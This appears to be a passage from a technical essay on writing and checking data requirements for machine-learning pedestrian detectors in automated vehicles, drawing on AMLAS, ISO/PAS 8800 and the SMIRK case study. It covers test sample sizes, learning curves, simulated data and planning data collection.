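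Neither rule covers a pedestrian who is half hidden behind a parked car. RQ14 requires the box to include the entire pedestrian, but one annotator may box only the visible half while another guesses where the legs are. RQ12 requires the data to include such people, so the team needs a rule for labelling them. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an accuracy requirement must cover partly hidden people, and suggest recording each pedestrian's position as the point closest to the roadway. For a car approaching a crossing, this point is a better choice than the centre of a box because it determines whether the person is within a metre of the crossing.

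Hawkins and colleagues also use the 10% rule, almost word for word, but as a requirement on the model. The phrase "all bounding boxes produced" can refer to the labels or to the model's output, since annotators and detectors both produce boxes. A project probably needs both rules, with a tighter limit for the labels, because testers cannot verify a 10% limit on the detector's boxes using labels that may also be 10% too large.

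#### Missing labels and missing negatives

Gauerhof and colleagues derive RQ16 from the limit on missed frames. If an annotator overlooks a person in the training data, the network is trained to treat that person as background. If the label is missing from the test data, testers do not count a failure to detect the person, and they count a correct detection as a false alarm. Nobody labels every pedestrian correctly in a large collection, so a usable version of RQ16 would set a maximum share of missing labels and have a second annotator check a random sample against that limit.

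The data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17, also omit examples of empty crossings, statues and posters of people, because no component requirement limits false alarms. Engineers apply the four properties only to requirements they already have, so the properties did not reveal this gap.

### Replacing "sufficient"

Five of the fourteen requirements, RQ9 to RQ13, call for a "sufficient" range. A reviewer cannot reject a data set for failing to meet that standard, because the word sets no minimum. However, Gauerhof and colleagues expect the vehicle's engineers to define the ranges in the ODD, including light, weather, and pedestrians' age, size, gait and pose. "Sufficient" is then an acceptable placeholder, as long as someone defines those ranges.

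Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK and deliberately removed the word:

| Subject | Crossing | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | sufficient range within the ODD | complete range within the ODD |
| Pedestrians | sufficient range within the ODD | all types in the ODD's population |
| Pace | not mentioned | from standing still to running at 15 km/h |
| Viewing angle | not mentioned | all angles of an upright pedestrian |
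| Distance | sufficient range up to the one needed | all distances from 10 to 100 m |
| Occlusion | sufficient range of levels | different levels |
| Failures | sufficient range of examples | a range of examples |

SMIRK's scenarios violate the new wording about pace because nobody in them stands still. Under the crossing project's wording, whether this is a gap would be a matter of opinion. The fastest pedestrian, at 4 m/s (14.4 km/h), also falls slightly short of 15 km/h.

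The last two rows are hardly more specific than before. Just two levels of occlusion would be enough to satisfy "different levels". SMIRK's ODD also contains no object that could hide a pedestrian, so partial views can presumably arise only when someone enters or leaves the picture. Training on such views exposes a detector to people cut off at the side, but not to people whose legs are behind a car bonnet.

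A requirement for "all types" can be checked only against a list of those types. Borg and colleagues took their list from the simulator's catalogue of human figures, and they mention traffic observations and accident statistics as the alternative. A team working on real roads would need those sources, because otherwise its list would contain only the types of people its members thought of.

A precisely worded requirement can also lack a justification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives sample requirements that a program can check, including two minimum image counts and an upper limit of 70% on how much of a labelled pedestrian may be hidden. Its boundary test accepts an image at 70.0% and rejects one at 70.1%, but annotators have to estimate the hidden part, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points means nothing. A data set in which every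 pedestrian is fully visible passes, because the requirement has no lower bound. The limit also excludes people who are 80% hidden, such as a child whose head shows above a parked car. The paper does not derive the limit from any hazard.

Another reply to the objection about "sufficient" is that the data for a condition are sufficient once a model trained on them meets its target in that condition on independent test images. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers find that a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight, so they collect more of them. The criterion is sound, but it applies to one model at a time and comes too late to plan the collection. Teams therefore need a written list of what the data must contain before training, as well as the test afterwards.

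### What SMIRK's matrix connects

Borg and colleagues record the links between requirements in a traceability matrix. Its rows are twelve requirements on the ML component, its columns are data requirements, and a cross means that the data requirement addresses the one in the row "at least partly". For the six performance targets, the crosses amount to this:

| Target | Linked data requirements |
|---|---|
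| Identifies pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | pace, angle, distance, occlusion, failures |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | types of pedestrian |
| At most one false positive per 1,000 images | types of other object, environment, pace, angle, distance, occlusion, failures |
| In 99% of five-image sequences, misses no pedestrian more than once | none |
| Position within 50 cm | distance, the three label rules |
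| At least ten images per second | none |

These links are most useful when a requirement changes. The 50 metres in the crossing example came from a faulty braking calculation. An engineer who corrects the calculation can follow the link from RQ1 to RQ11 and adjust the distances in the data. Without the link, the old figure could remain in the collection plan for years.

Tracing only works if the links are right, and several of SMIRK's look wrong. The targets for accuracy (93%) and miss rate (7%) measure nearly the same thing, yet they share no data requirements. According to the matrix, a team could drop the requirement on distances without affecting the miss rate, or leave out whole types of pedestrian without affecting the accuracy. The matrix also doesn't link the label rules to the miss rate, although a missing label can cause a miss.

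The target for sequences, the strictest target for missed pedestrians, is not linked to any data requirement. Testing it requires runs of consecutive images. SMIRK's data contain them because the developers recorded ten images per second, but the requirements would have allowed them to collect single frames instead.

The matrix also lacks a column for the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples. Borg and colleagues say they included that requirement mainly to align with Gauerhof and colleagues and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors, but it is relevant to ghost braking. About 2% of SMIRK's development images show no pedestrian (1.75% are empty and 0.23% contain a cylinder). This share is within the 0–10% that the supplier of the detection software recommends, but nobody derived it from the false-positive target.

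A cross in the matrix records that a data requirement contributes to a target. Even if every cross is correct, the matrix gives no reason to believe that the linked requirements are together enough to meet the target. The satisfaction argument depends on such a reason, and a complete matrix can give the false impression that someone has supplied it.

Under AMLAS, the justification report has to argue that the data requirements are sufficient. The SMIRK team used a formal inspection in place of that report. Reviewers from the project's partner organisations each examined the data specification from an assigned perspective. They compared their findings two weeks later, and those who had found problems checked the corrections. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. If one reviewer finds 10 defects and another finds 12, and 6 are the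 same, the simplest estimate of the total is 10 × 12 / 6 = 20. The two have found 16 of them, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. It cannot account for a condition that nobody in the project thinks of.

An experiment would give stronger evidence for a link. Developers could remove all images of children from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much the miss rate for children rises. A large rise would confirm that the requirement matters, while no change would suggest that the link is wrong or that the model already learns the same thing from other images. Each link tested this way needs another training run, so a team would reserve the experiment for the links most important to the safety case. The experiment can show only that the data help, so the team would still need the test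 results to judge whether they help enough.

### The data set life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS treats data management as one of six stages. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the data set its own life cycle, with a subclause for each part: safety analysis, requirements development, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues describe this life cycle as a V, which car makers also use for software, in which every specification step on the left has a matching check on the right.

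Verification checks whether the data meet the written requirements, for example by counting the children in the images. Validation checks whether the data suit their intended use, which they may not do even if every count is right. Maintenance continues after the car goes on sale, because new vehicles or fashions may make old images less typical.

ISO/PAS 8800 has nine properties in place of the four in AMLAS. The explanations below follow Abbaspour and colleagues, with pedestrian examples added:

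| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels are of known, adequate quality | Nobody has measured how many labels are wrong |
| Completeness | Data and metadata cover the input space | No images at night, though the car drives at night |
| Correctness | Data correspond to the real phenomenon | Simulated rain that does not wet the road |
| Independence | No information leaks between data sets | Frames from one video in both training and test data |
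| Integrity | Processing and storage have not corrupted the data | A conversion step shifts all boxes by ten pixels |
| Representativeness | The distribution fits the intended ODD | Nearly all images come from one city |
| Temporality | Data are still current | No electric scooters |
| Traceability | Others can reconstruct which data the team used | Nobody knows which version trained the model |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the data objectively | "A sufficient range" |

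Independence is the most important addition, because without it the test results mean little. Successive frames are almost identical at 30 images per second, so if a team splits frames at random between training and test sets, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training data, and the detector can score well by memorizing the training images. Keeping each video entirely within one set is not always enough. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test recordings often came from the same places. When the researchers split the data by location instead, road-mapping models performed significantly worse.

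A data requirement can prevent this by naming what must not recur: "No place, recording drive or recognisable person shall appear in more than one data set." SMIRK's developers separated the human figures in this way, but all three data sets share the same simulated surroundings. Abbaspour and colleagues list data from identical environments as a common violation of independence. SMIRK's ODD permits little else, so the tests may be fair for that simulated road and still provide no evidence about another.

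Independence can also conflict with completeness. SMIRK's requirement to include all types of pedestrian should hold for each data set, but the only child figure had to stay out of the development data so that it would be new in the verification data. The development data therefore do not meet the requirement. The remedy is to add figures, because rewording the requirement cannot make one child figure serve both purposes. Each data requirement should also name the data sets it applies to, which would have exposed the problem when the requirements were written.

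Aviation has a similar list. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to write data quality requirements covering the origin of the data, the annotation process, format, accuracy and resolution, protection against corruption, completeness, representativeness, and independence between the data sets. EASA also asks applicants to trace the data from their origin through every processing step. RQ4 to RQ17 trace in the other direction, up to the vehicle. A pedestrian project needs both traces to record why an image of a child at 50 metres is in the data, which camera took it, and how software processed it afterwards. The concept paper is guidance, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, so aviation's requirements, like ISO/PAS 8800, are still changing.

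### Balance against real frequencies

ISO/PAS 8800 lists representativeness and AMLAS lists balance, but neither lists both. The properties can conflict. If 5% of the pedestrians on the road are children, 5% of the pedestrians in a representative data set are children, but RQ17 would require about as many children as adults.

The mix of adults and children in the test data can determine whether a detector passes. The detector in the earlier example misses 6% of adults and 26% of children. When children make up 5% of the test data, it just meets SMIRK's limit. On balanced test data, it misses 16% and fails.

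Balancing the training data can make a classifier overestimate the probability of a pedestrian on the road. Suppose that half of the training images contain a pedestrian but only one road image in 100 does. If the classifier is well calibrated on the training images, a reported probability of 90% is correct only when pedestrians are present half of the time. At the real frequency, the same evidence supports a probability of only about 8%. If the engineers leave the braking threshold unchanged, the car will brake far too often when no pedestrian is present.

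The usual reply is that the data sets have different purposes and need not share a distribution. Developers can heavily overrepresent children in the training data so that the network learns to recognise them, and then correct the threshold for real frequencies. Testers can report results for each group separately, so that the mix of groups in the test data does not affect any group's result. When they need a figure for the crash calculation, they can weight the groups by their real frequencies. Hawkins and colleagues also accept imbalance if the team justifies it.

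This resolves the conflict if the requirements state it explicitly. As worded, RQ17 applies to "the data" in general. Under AMLAS, the verification data concentrate on difficult cases, so they are neither balanced nor representative. A team that follows RQ17 for the other two data sets therefore has to add a requirement for a representative sample, or for reliable figures on how often each condition occurs.

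### A safety analysis of night-time data

Engineers can overlook a data requirement even if they meet all the ones they wrote, so ISO/PAS 8800 includes a safety analysis of the data set itself. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four methods, starting with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team combines each intention in a design with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and asks what the resulting deviation would cause. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a lack of night-time pedestrians in the data as an example of a gap that a HAZOP can find.

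Suppose that the car maker extends the ODD of the crossing example from daylight to night. The first draft of the new data requirement reads: "The data shall include pedestrians at crossings by day and at night." The team applies the guidewords to the night-time part:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No pedestrians at night | Test drivers finish work at dusk | The detector knows people only in daylight, and the car may not stop |
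| Less | Pedestrians only under street lamps | Drivers stay on busy main roads, where people are easy to find | The detector misses people at unlit crossings, while the average for "night" looks good |
| Wrong | Dark figures without labels | Annotators cannot see them in a single frame | Training teaches the detector to ignore them, and the test does not count the misses |

The draft already rules out the "no" row. It does not rule out "less", because a data set full of people under street lamps satisfies it. The team asks what makes a person at an unlit crossing hard to see, and arrives at distance from the headlights, the brightness of clothing, and body size. It then writes a new requirement:

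*N1. Each data set shall include pedestrians at unlit crossings at night. They shall include adults and children, in dark and in light clothing, in every ten-metre band from 10 to 60 metres.*

This gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations, which a program can count if annotators record the attributes. The number of people needed in each combination is a separate calculation. N1 has two parents: RQ2, because unlit crossings are now within the ODD, and RQ1, because of the 50 metres. The last band leaves a margin beyond 50 metres.

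The "wrong" row leads to a rule for annotators. A person who is invisible at 50 metres usually becomes visible as the car approaches, so annotators can find the person in a later frame and work backwards:

*N2. Annotators shall label each pedestrian in a night-time recording from the clearest frame backwards. Where they know that a person is present but cannot make the person out, they shall use a separate label.*

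These cases need a separate label because an ordinary one would train the network to report people in patches of plain darkness. Developers leave these cases out of training, and testers count them as misses. If many such cases occur at 50 metres, more data will not help, because the camera does not record enough light. The team then has to take the problem back to the vehicle's engineers, who can lower the vehicle's speed at night or add a sensor that works in the dark.

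The quality of a HAZOP depends on the people who take part, and Abbaspour and colleagues note that it takes a lot of labour. The other three methods approach the same data differently.

A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to combinations of causes. For the unlit crossing, one branch shows that a gap in the training data goes undetected before deployment only if the test data have the same gap. If each gap has a probability of 10% and they arise independently, the probability of both is 1%. If the same drivers collected both datasets on the same lit streets, the probability of both gaps is close to 10%. This is a reason for the AMLAS rule that separate people gather the verification data.

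*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cause tree for a system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The ISO 26262 analysis had assigned the function no integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but the tree showed how a hidden learning problem could make the car activate the function on an unsuitable road. Driver supervision is therefore not a good reason to skip the data analysis. The remedy in this case was a requirement for diverse sensing, so finding a learning problem does not always lead to a data requirement.

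Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from single faults to their effects. Process FMEA looks for these faults in the steps of collecting and labelling data. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give the example of 11,000 images of which only 9,500 have annotations. An engineer would check which 1,500 lack them, because if the annotation tool skipped the darkest images, the dataset may not meet N1 even though the cameras recorded everything N1 requires. FMEA is good at finding faults like this, but it can miss failures that arise only when several faults combine.

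In STPA, the analyst treats the data process as a set of decisions and identifies when each would be unsafe. For example, the decision to stop collecting data is unsafe if the project manager relies on a report of 50,000 night-time images and most of them show empty roads. The report must therefore give the number of pedestrians in each of the 20 combinations as well as the number of images.

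## How much data the requirement calls for

N1, the requirement for pedestrians at unlit crossings, lists 20 combinations of age, clothing and distance, but one person in each would satisfy it. Engineers have to add a count, which they work out differently for test data and training data. For test data, they can use statistics to calculate how many pedestrians are needed to show that a detector meets its target, whatever kind of network it uses. The amount of training data needed to produce such a detector depends on the network and the images, so developers have to estimate it from experiments.

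### Testing with no misses allowed

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all n pedestrians in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of passing a detector that is no better than the limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If the detector finds all n people, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p. For small p, n is roughly 3/p.

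| Limit to be shown | Sample size with no failures |
|---|---|
| 7% of pedestrians missed | 42 pedestrians |
| 1% of pedestrians missed | 299 pedestrians |
| 1 wrong reaction in 100,000 encounters | about 300,000 encounters |
| 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | about 3 × 10⁸ hours |

The last row amounts to 34,000 years of driving, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving continuously. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving recorded by Waymo, less than a six-hundredth of that amount. The developers would also have to justify reusing the evidence each time they changed the software.

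Developers fall into what Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap" when they build the car first and then try to prove its safety by driving it. Werling and colleagues avoid the trap by testing redundant sensors separately, as in their three-sensor example with 1,000 encounters. The failure probability they calculate in that example is an average estimate, and setting each sensor's miss rate at its 95% upper limit makes it nearly six times as high.

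The 1,000 encounters are also too few to check that the sensors fail independently, and the saving in test data depends on that independence. If they do fail independently at the estimated rates, two sensors would miss the same person about once in 90,000 encounters. Even if such double misses were 50 times as common, 1,000 encounters would probably contain none.

A test that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 5% of people meets SMIRK's 7% limit, but it has only a 12% chance of finding all 42 people in the sample. Testers can allow some misses if they use a larger sample, such as one miss among 66 people. To give the 5% detector a 90% chance of passing, they need about 1,200 people. The sample has to grow as the detector's true miss rate gets closer to the limit.

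### Counting people instead of frames

The formula requires independent samples, so testers cannot count neighbouring video frames separately. The Caltech data set, a standard collection for pedestrian detection, has 350,000 labelled boxes in 250,000 frames. But these boxes show only about 2,300 different pedestrians, according to *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection* (2019). Each person therefore appears about 152 times on average.

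Statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where m is the number of boxes per person and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results for the same person. If ρ is 1, the 350,000 boxes are worth 2,300 samples. They are worth about 4,600 if ρ is 0.5 and about 22,000 if it is 0.1. Testers can estimate ρ from their results, or simply count each person once.

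Skipping frames reduces the repetition but does not remove it. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016) describes the usual Caltech test, which takes every 30th frame, or one image per second. An average person stays in view for 152 frames, or about five seconds, and so still appears in about five test images.

Baniodeh and colleagues report 541 million training examples, cut from 59.8 million 30-second driving segments. Each example covers 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so consecutive examples share 14.5 seconds of driving. This overlap may help training, but it means the number of examples greatly overstates how many different situations the model has seen.

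The gap can be much wider in a simulator. SMIRK's 92,592 verification images within 50 metres show at most four of the project's eight human figures. Even if those four were a random sample of people's appearances and the detector recognised all of them, it could still fail consistently on up to 53% of other appearances, according to the zero-failure formula.

### A count for each slice

A large overall sample provides little evidence about a group it barely contains, so engineers apply the calculation to each slice for which they have set a limit. With a limit of 7%, the 20 combinations in N1 require 20 × 42 = 840 results with no misses.

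Even a very good detector, one that misses only 1% of people, would almost certainly fail that test. It has a 66% chance of finding all 42 people in one combination, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in all 20. A more practical plan is to test 150 people in each combination and allow up to five misses. Passing would still show a miss rate below 7% at 95% confidence, and the same detector would pass all 20 tests about nine times in ten.

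The plan needs 3,000 results, which can come from 600 people because the car records each person in all five distance bands as it approaches a crossing. The team can use 150 people for each of the four combinations of age and clothing, provided that it counts each person only once in each band.

### The example minimums of 2,200 and 10,000

Published data requirements do not always include such a calculation. Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test data and at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validating a semantic segmentation model, which assigns a class such as "pedestrian" to every pixel. They use these requirements to illustrate verification methods and do not derive either number from a safety target. In their case study, reviewers trace the 10,000 images to a requirement on the AI system and check that the volume is "statistically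 adequate", but the paper includes no calculation of how many images are needed.

Two data sets of 2,200 frames can both satisfy the requirement but support different limits on the detector's miss rate. If each frame contains a different pedestrian and the detector finds all of them, its miss rate is below 0.14% at 95% confidence. But 2,200 consecutive frames at 30 per second last only 73 seconds. With 152 frames per person, as in Caltech, they show about 14 people, and finding all 14 shows only that the miss rate is below about 19%.

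For a limit of 1%, a usable requirement would be: "The test data shall contain at least 299 different pedestrians in each listed slice, and the detector shall miss none of them." A reviewer could recalculate the number whenever the limit changed.

A formula of this kind cannot give the figure of 10,000 images, because no sample size guarantees that training will succeed. 10,000 correctly labelled pictures of empty roads would also meet the requirement as worded. To justify the number, developers would need results showing how their own model's error falls as they add data.

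### Why theory does not provide a training count

In principle, a generalisation bound could provide the number without experiments. It limits how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest bounds is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where M is the number of different models that training could produce, n is the number of independent examples, and 1 − δ is the confidence.

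A network with 25 million 32-bit parameters has M = 2^(800,000,000) possible settings, so ln M is about 555 million. With 10,000 images, the bound on how far the true error can exceed the training error is 16,600 percentage points, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 7 points would take 57 billion independent images.

The bound is so loose because it covers every possible setting of the network, including those that memorise the training images and fail on everything else. Training often finds settings that do much better, but this formula does not account for that. More refined bounds exist, but Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) remark in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* that such results are typically tight only for unlimited data, if at all.

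The same formula works well for a finished model. If developers fix the model before they see the test data, M is 1, and 306 independent images limit the gap to 7 points at 95% confidence. If they try 1,000 versions on the same images and keep the best, M is 1,000, and they need about 1,010 images for the same limit. This is a statistical reason for the AMLAS rule that developers must not see the verification data while they are still choosing a model.

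### Learning curves

Developers can instead train the same network on increasing amounts of data and plot the error. The result often fits a learning curve of the form

error = a·n^(−b) + c,

where a sets the scale, b is the rate of improvement, and c is the error that remains however much data of the same kind they add. Wrong labels or people who are too small to recognise can contribute to c.

If c is negligible and b is 0.3, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10 times as much data. A detector that misses 16% of people after training on 10,000 images would miss 8% after 100,000 and 4% after a million. It would reach SMIRK's 7% limit at about 157,000 images.

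If c is 5% instead, the same detector would need 2.9 million images to reach a 7% miss rate. Developers could easily confuse the two cases, because at 5,000 images the curves predict miss rates of 19.7% and 18.5%. If c is above 7%, no amount of similar data is enough, and the team has to improve the labels, the camera or the network.

#### Estimating the amount in rounds

Mahmood and colleagues turn learning curves into a procedure for planning data collection:

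1. Train the model on several subsets of the available data, each containing the one before.
2. Fit a curve to the scores and calculate the amount of data at which it reaches the target.
3. Collect that amount, retrain the model and measure its score.
4. If the score is still too low, add the new result to the curve and repeat.

They tried four types of curve on image classification, object detection and segmentation. In one example, a classifier needed 900,000 images from the ImageNet collection to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the data needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images. The learning curve is nearly flat at that point, so a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the number of images.

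For the same reason, the curve that predicts accuracy best may give a poor estimate of how much data is needed. With only a tenth of ImageNet available, an arctangent curve had by far the smallest prediction error of the four, but it would have led the team to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times the amount needed.

The other three curves usually gave estimates that were too low. Mahmood and colleagues corrected for this by aiming for a score slightly above the real target, with a margin learned from an earlier data set. With this correction and up to five rounds of collection, the simulated teams usually collected between one and two times the minimum. With a single round, the correction could lead to a large overestimate. In one road-mapping case, it raised the estimate from 58% of the required amount to about 25 times the required amount (28 in the paper's text).

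Developers may have only a handful of examples of a rare group, such as wheelchair users. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found that error often falls slowly at first and then faster as examples are added. A simple curve fitted to the slow part can overestimate the data needed, by a factor of 12 in one example. They fit the early part separately and limit each round of collection to the range where the prediction is still reasonably certain. This reduced the factor to 1.2 after two rounds in the example, and reduced overestimation by 91% across ten object detection data sets.

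#### How far to trust the curve

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that the slope of the curve at only 50 chest X-rays strongly correlated with the model's final performance. But *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of such extrapolation as variable. A correlation can help developers choose between tasks or models even when it is too imprecise to set a collection budget.

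More data can make a model worse. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, examined learning curves for classifiers of tabular data and found that about 14% departed significantly from the expected steady, slowing improvement. In some, the error rose before falling again, while in others it rose and did not come back down. The share was 28% for a simple type of neural network. These data sets are much smaller than image collections and very different from them, so the percentages may not apply to pedestrian detectors. The findings still give developers a reason to measure the error each time they add data.

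*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at NVIDIA of how well results from smaller datasets predict the amount of data needed. A network was trained to predict the car's path from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. A curve fitted to results from up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192. For turns, the prediction was 2,789 hours for an accuracy that also took 8,192.

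They then estimated how much more driving would improve the overall result:

| Further reduction in error | Additional driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

According to the fitted curve, no amount of additional driving data would reduce this network's error more than about 7% below its level at 8,192 hours. A larger network matched the smaller one's final accuracy with only about 3,000 hours. An estimate of the training data needed therefore applies only to one network, and the team has to redo it if the network changes.

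### Rare cases

The curves in that study also differ between manoeuvres. Performance improved more for keeping in lane, which makes up 91.8% of the data, than for changing lanes, which makes up 3%. A pedestrian detector could also keep improving for adults in daylight while learning little about children at night. Developers therefore need to plot a learning curve for each important slice of the data by varying the number of examples in that slice.

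Waiting for rare cases to appear takes a long time. The Caltech recordings contain about 230 different pedestrians per hour. At that rate, if one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a team would need about 1,300 hours of city driving to record 299 wheelchair users for a test. If all 299 must be recorded at night, and the team records 9% of its data at night, as Naumann and colleagues did, it would need about 14,500 hours, assuming the streets are as busy at night as during the day.

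Selecting data deliberately is much more efficient than adding it at random. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones. A larger network may also need fewer rare examples. In *STELLAR* (2026), increasing a 3D perception model from 96 to 483 million parameters reduced its error rate on rare and difficult cases by 25%. Neither approach reduces the number of people needed for the test, which depends only on the limit and the confidence level.

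### What simulated images can replace

Developers who fill gaps in the training data with simulated images can test the detector on real people to see whether the images helped, so they don't need to prove that the images are realistic. If a detector trained partly on simulated wheelchair users reliably finds real ones, it doesn't matter that the simulated wheels looked slightly wrong.

The benefit depends on which images developers add. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary single-camera videos into synchronised views for a car's several cameras. Training on the generated videos made driving models more robust in rare situations, but the gain depended on how well the source videos matched those situations. Some visual artefacts and camera biases remained. The driving tests were simulated, so they do not measure how much such videos would reduce a detector's miss rate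 for real pedestrians.

Results can also change when a model moves between real and simulated images. Naumann and colleagues trained models on real driving and tested them in a simulator. The error on real recordings kept falling up to 8,192 hours of training data, but the distance the simulated car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing after 256 hours, at about one kilometre. Altering the training images to better match the simulator did not help. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to situations missing from the training data, so the appearance of the images may not be the main cause. The models' scores on real recordings did not predict how they would drive in the simulator.

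Realism matters much more for test data. Abbaspour and colleagues propose generating scenes with hazardous shadows and adding them to the test set as evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. A failure in such a scene gives engineers something specific to investigate on the road, but a success is weaker evidence. If a detector finds 299 of 299 simulated pedestrians, its miss rate is below 1% for simulated pedestrians but may be different for real ones. The requirement for 2,200 frames sensibly specifies real-world data, so generated scenes cannot count towards it.

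Engineers could measure the difference by recreating real scenes in the simulator and running the detector on both versions. The real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated one by more than the share of scenes in which the results differ. To show that this share is below 1%, the engineers need 299 scenes with identical results, each with a different real person. If those people are wheelchair users at night, the engineers already have enough real data to test the 1% limit directly. Simulation can reduce the real test data needed for a rare group only if the difference measured on common groups also applies to the rare one. Checking that assumption requires real examples of the rare group.

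## How the requirement shapes data collection and training

A collection plan begins with a comparison between the data that the requirements call for and the data the team already has. Suppose the crossing project extends its ODD to dusk. Its verification data must now include 150 different children in each of four dusk conditions, a sample that permits up to five misses against a 7% limit. With invented figures, the gap table might look like this:

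| Condition at dusk | Required | In hand | Gap | New children per hour, city routes | New children per hour, routes near schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, child in full view | 150 | 170 | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Wet road | 150 | 60 | 90 | 3 | 9 |
| Oncoming headlights behind the child | 150 | 38 | 112 | 2 | 4 |
| Child partly hidden by a parked car | 150 | 24 | 126 | 0.6 | 3 |

Each hour of driving records children for every row, so the row that fills most slowly determines the total driving time. That row takes 210 hours on city routes or 42 hours near schools. Dusk lasts about 40 minutes, so one car would need 63 evenings to collect 42 hours. In Britain, children walk home from school at dusk only in midwinter, so a team that discovers the gap in spring may have to wait until the next winter to fill it.

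### Filling the gaps at least cost

With several sources of data, the plan becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise Σₛ cₛ·xₛ, subject to Σₛ rₛ,g·xₛ ≥ gap(g) for every condition g.

Here xₛ is the number of hours recorded from source s, cₛ is the cost of each hour, and rₛ,g is the number of new people each hour yields in condition g. After 28 hours near schools, only the last row is incomplete, with 42 more children to record. Recording them would take another 14 hours, so staging the scene with volunteers is worthwhile only if it costs less than those 14 hours.

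*Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) extends this planning to several rounds. After each round, the team re-evaluates the model and decides how much more data to buy, from sources that may include synthetic images. Abbaspour and colleagues also count the costs of storage, annotation and training. These costs can reverse the choice of route if the cheapest hour of driving produces the images that are hardest to label.

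The cheapest plan can keep the data sets from being independent, because a few school routes will repeatedly show the same streets and children. The team should assign each school to one data set before anyone drives there.

A small count leaves open whether the detector itself is weak. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, accept a model's performance s in a condition o if

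P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where τ is the target and 1 − α is the required confidence. They distinguish data gaps, where there are too few examples to judge, from confirmed performance gaps. Say the detector misses two of the 24 partly hidden children. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is below 7% is now about 25%, and the team needs more test data before it can decide anything. If the detector misses 20 of 150, the probability is well below 1%. The team then has to improve the detector, probably by collecting other partly hidden children for the development data.

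### Matching the sensors to the vehicle

The recording cars should carry the production car's camera at the same height and angle. On a flat road, a person's feet appear f·k/d pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, k is the camera's height and d is the distance. Some single-camera systems estimate distance from this position. If such a system is trained on recordings from a van with its camera at 2 metres and then runs in a car with its camera at 1.3 metres, it will estimate that a person 20 metres away is 31 metres away.

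Camera tilt matters even more. With SMIRK's focal length and a camera at 1.3 metres, the feet of a person 50 metres away are 24 pixels below the horizon. Tilting the camera by one degree moves the feet by 16 pixels, so the person can seem to be 30 or 150 metres away, depending on the direction of the tilt. The recording team therefore has to calibrate the camera regularly and store the result with each drive. Stereo cameras and lidar avoid this error because they measure distance in other ways.

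A recording car may also carry a lidar that the production car lacks, to help annotators find people in the dark. But as Abbaspour and colleagues note, lidar performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and its measurements are so sparse that it can miss small objects. Annotators can therefore rely on it least in cases such as a distant child in heavy rain.

Teams often compress recordings to save storage. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend compressing every data set in the same way and comparing models trained on original and compressed data, with rare safety-critical scenarios included in the comparison. An average result would not show whether compression makes a model more likely to miss a child in a dark coat at dusk, who may barely stand out from the background.

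### Labelling instructions and label error

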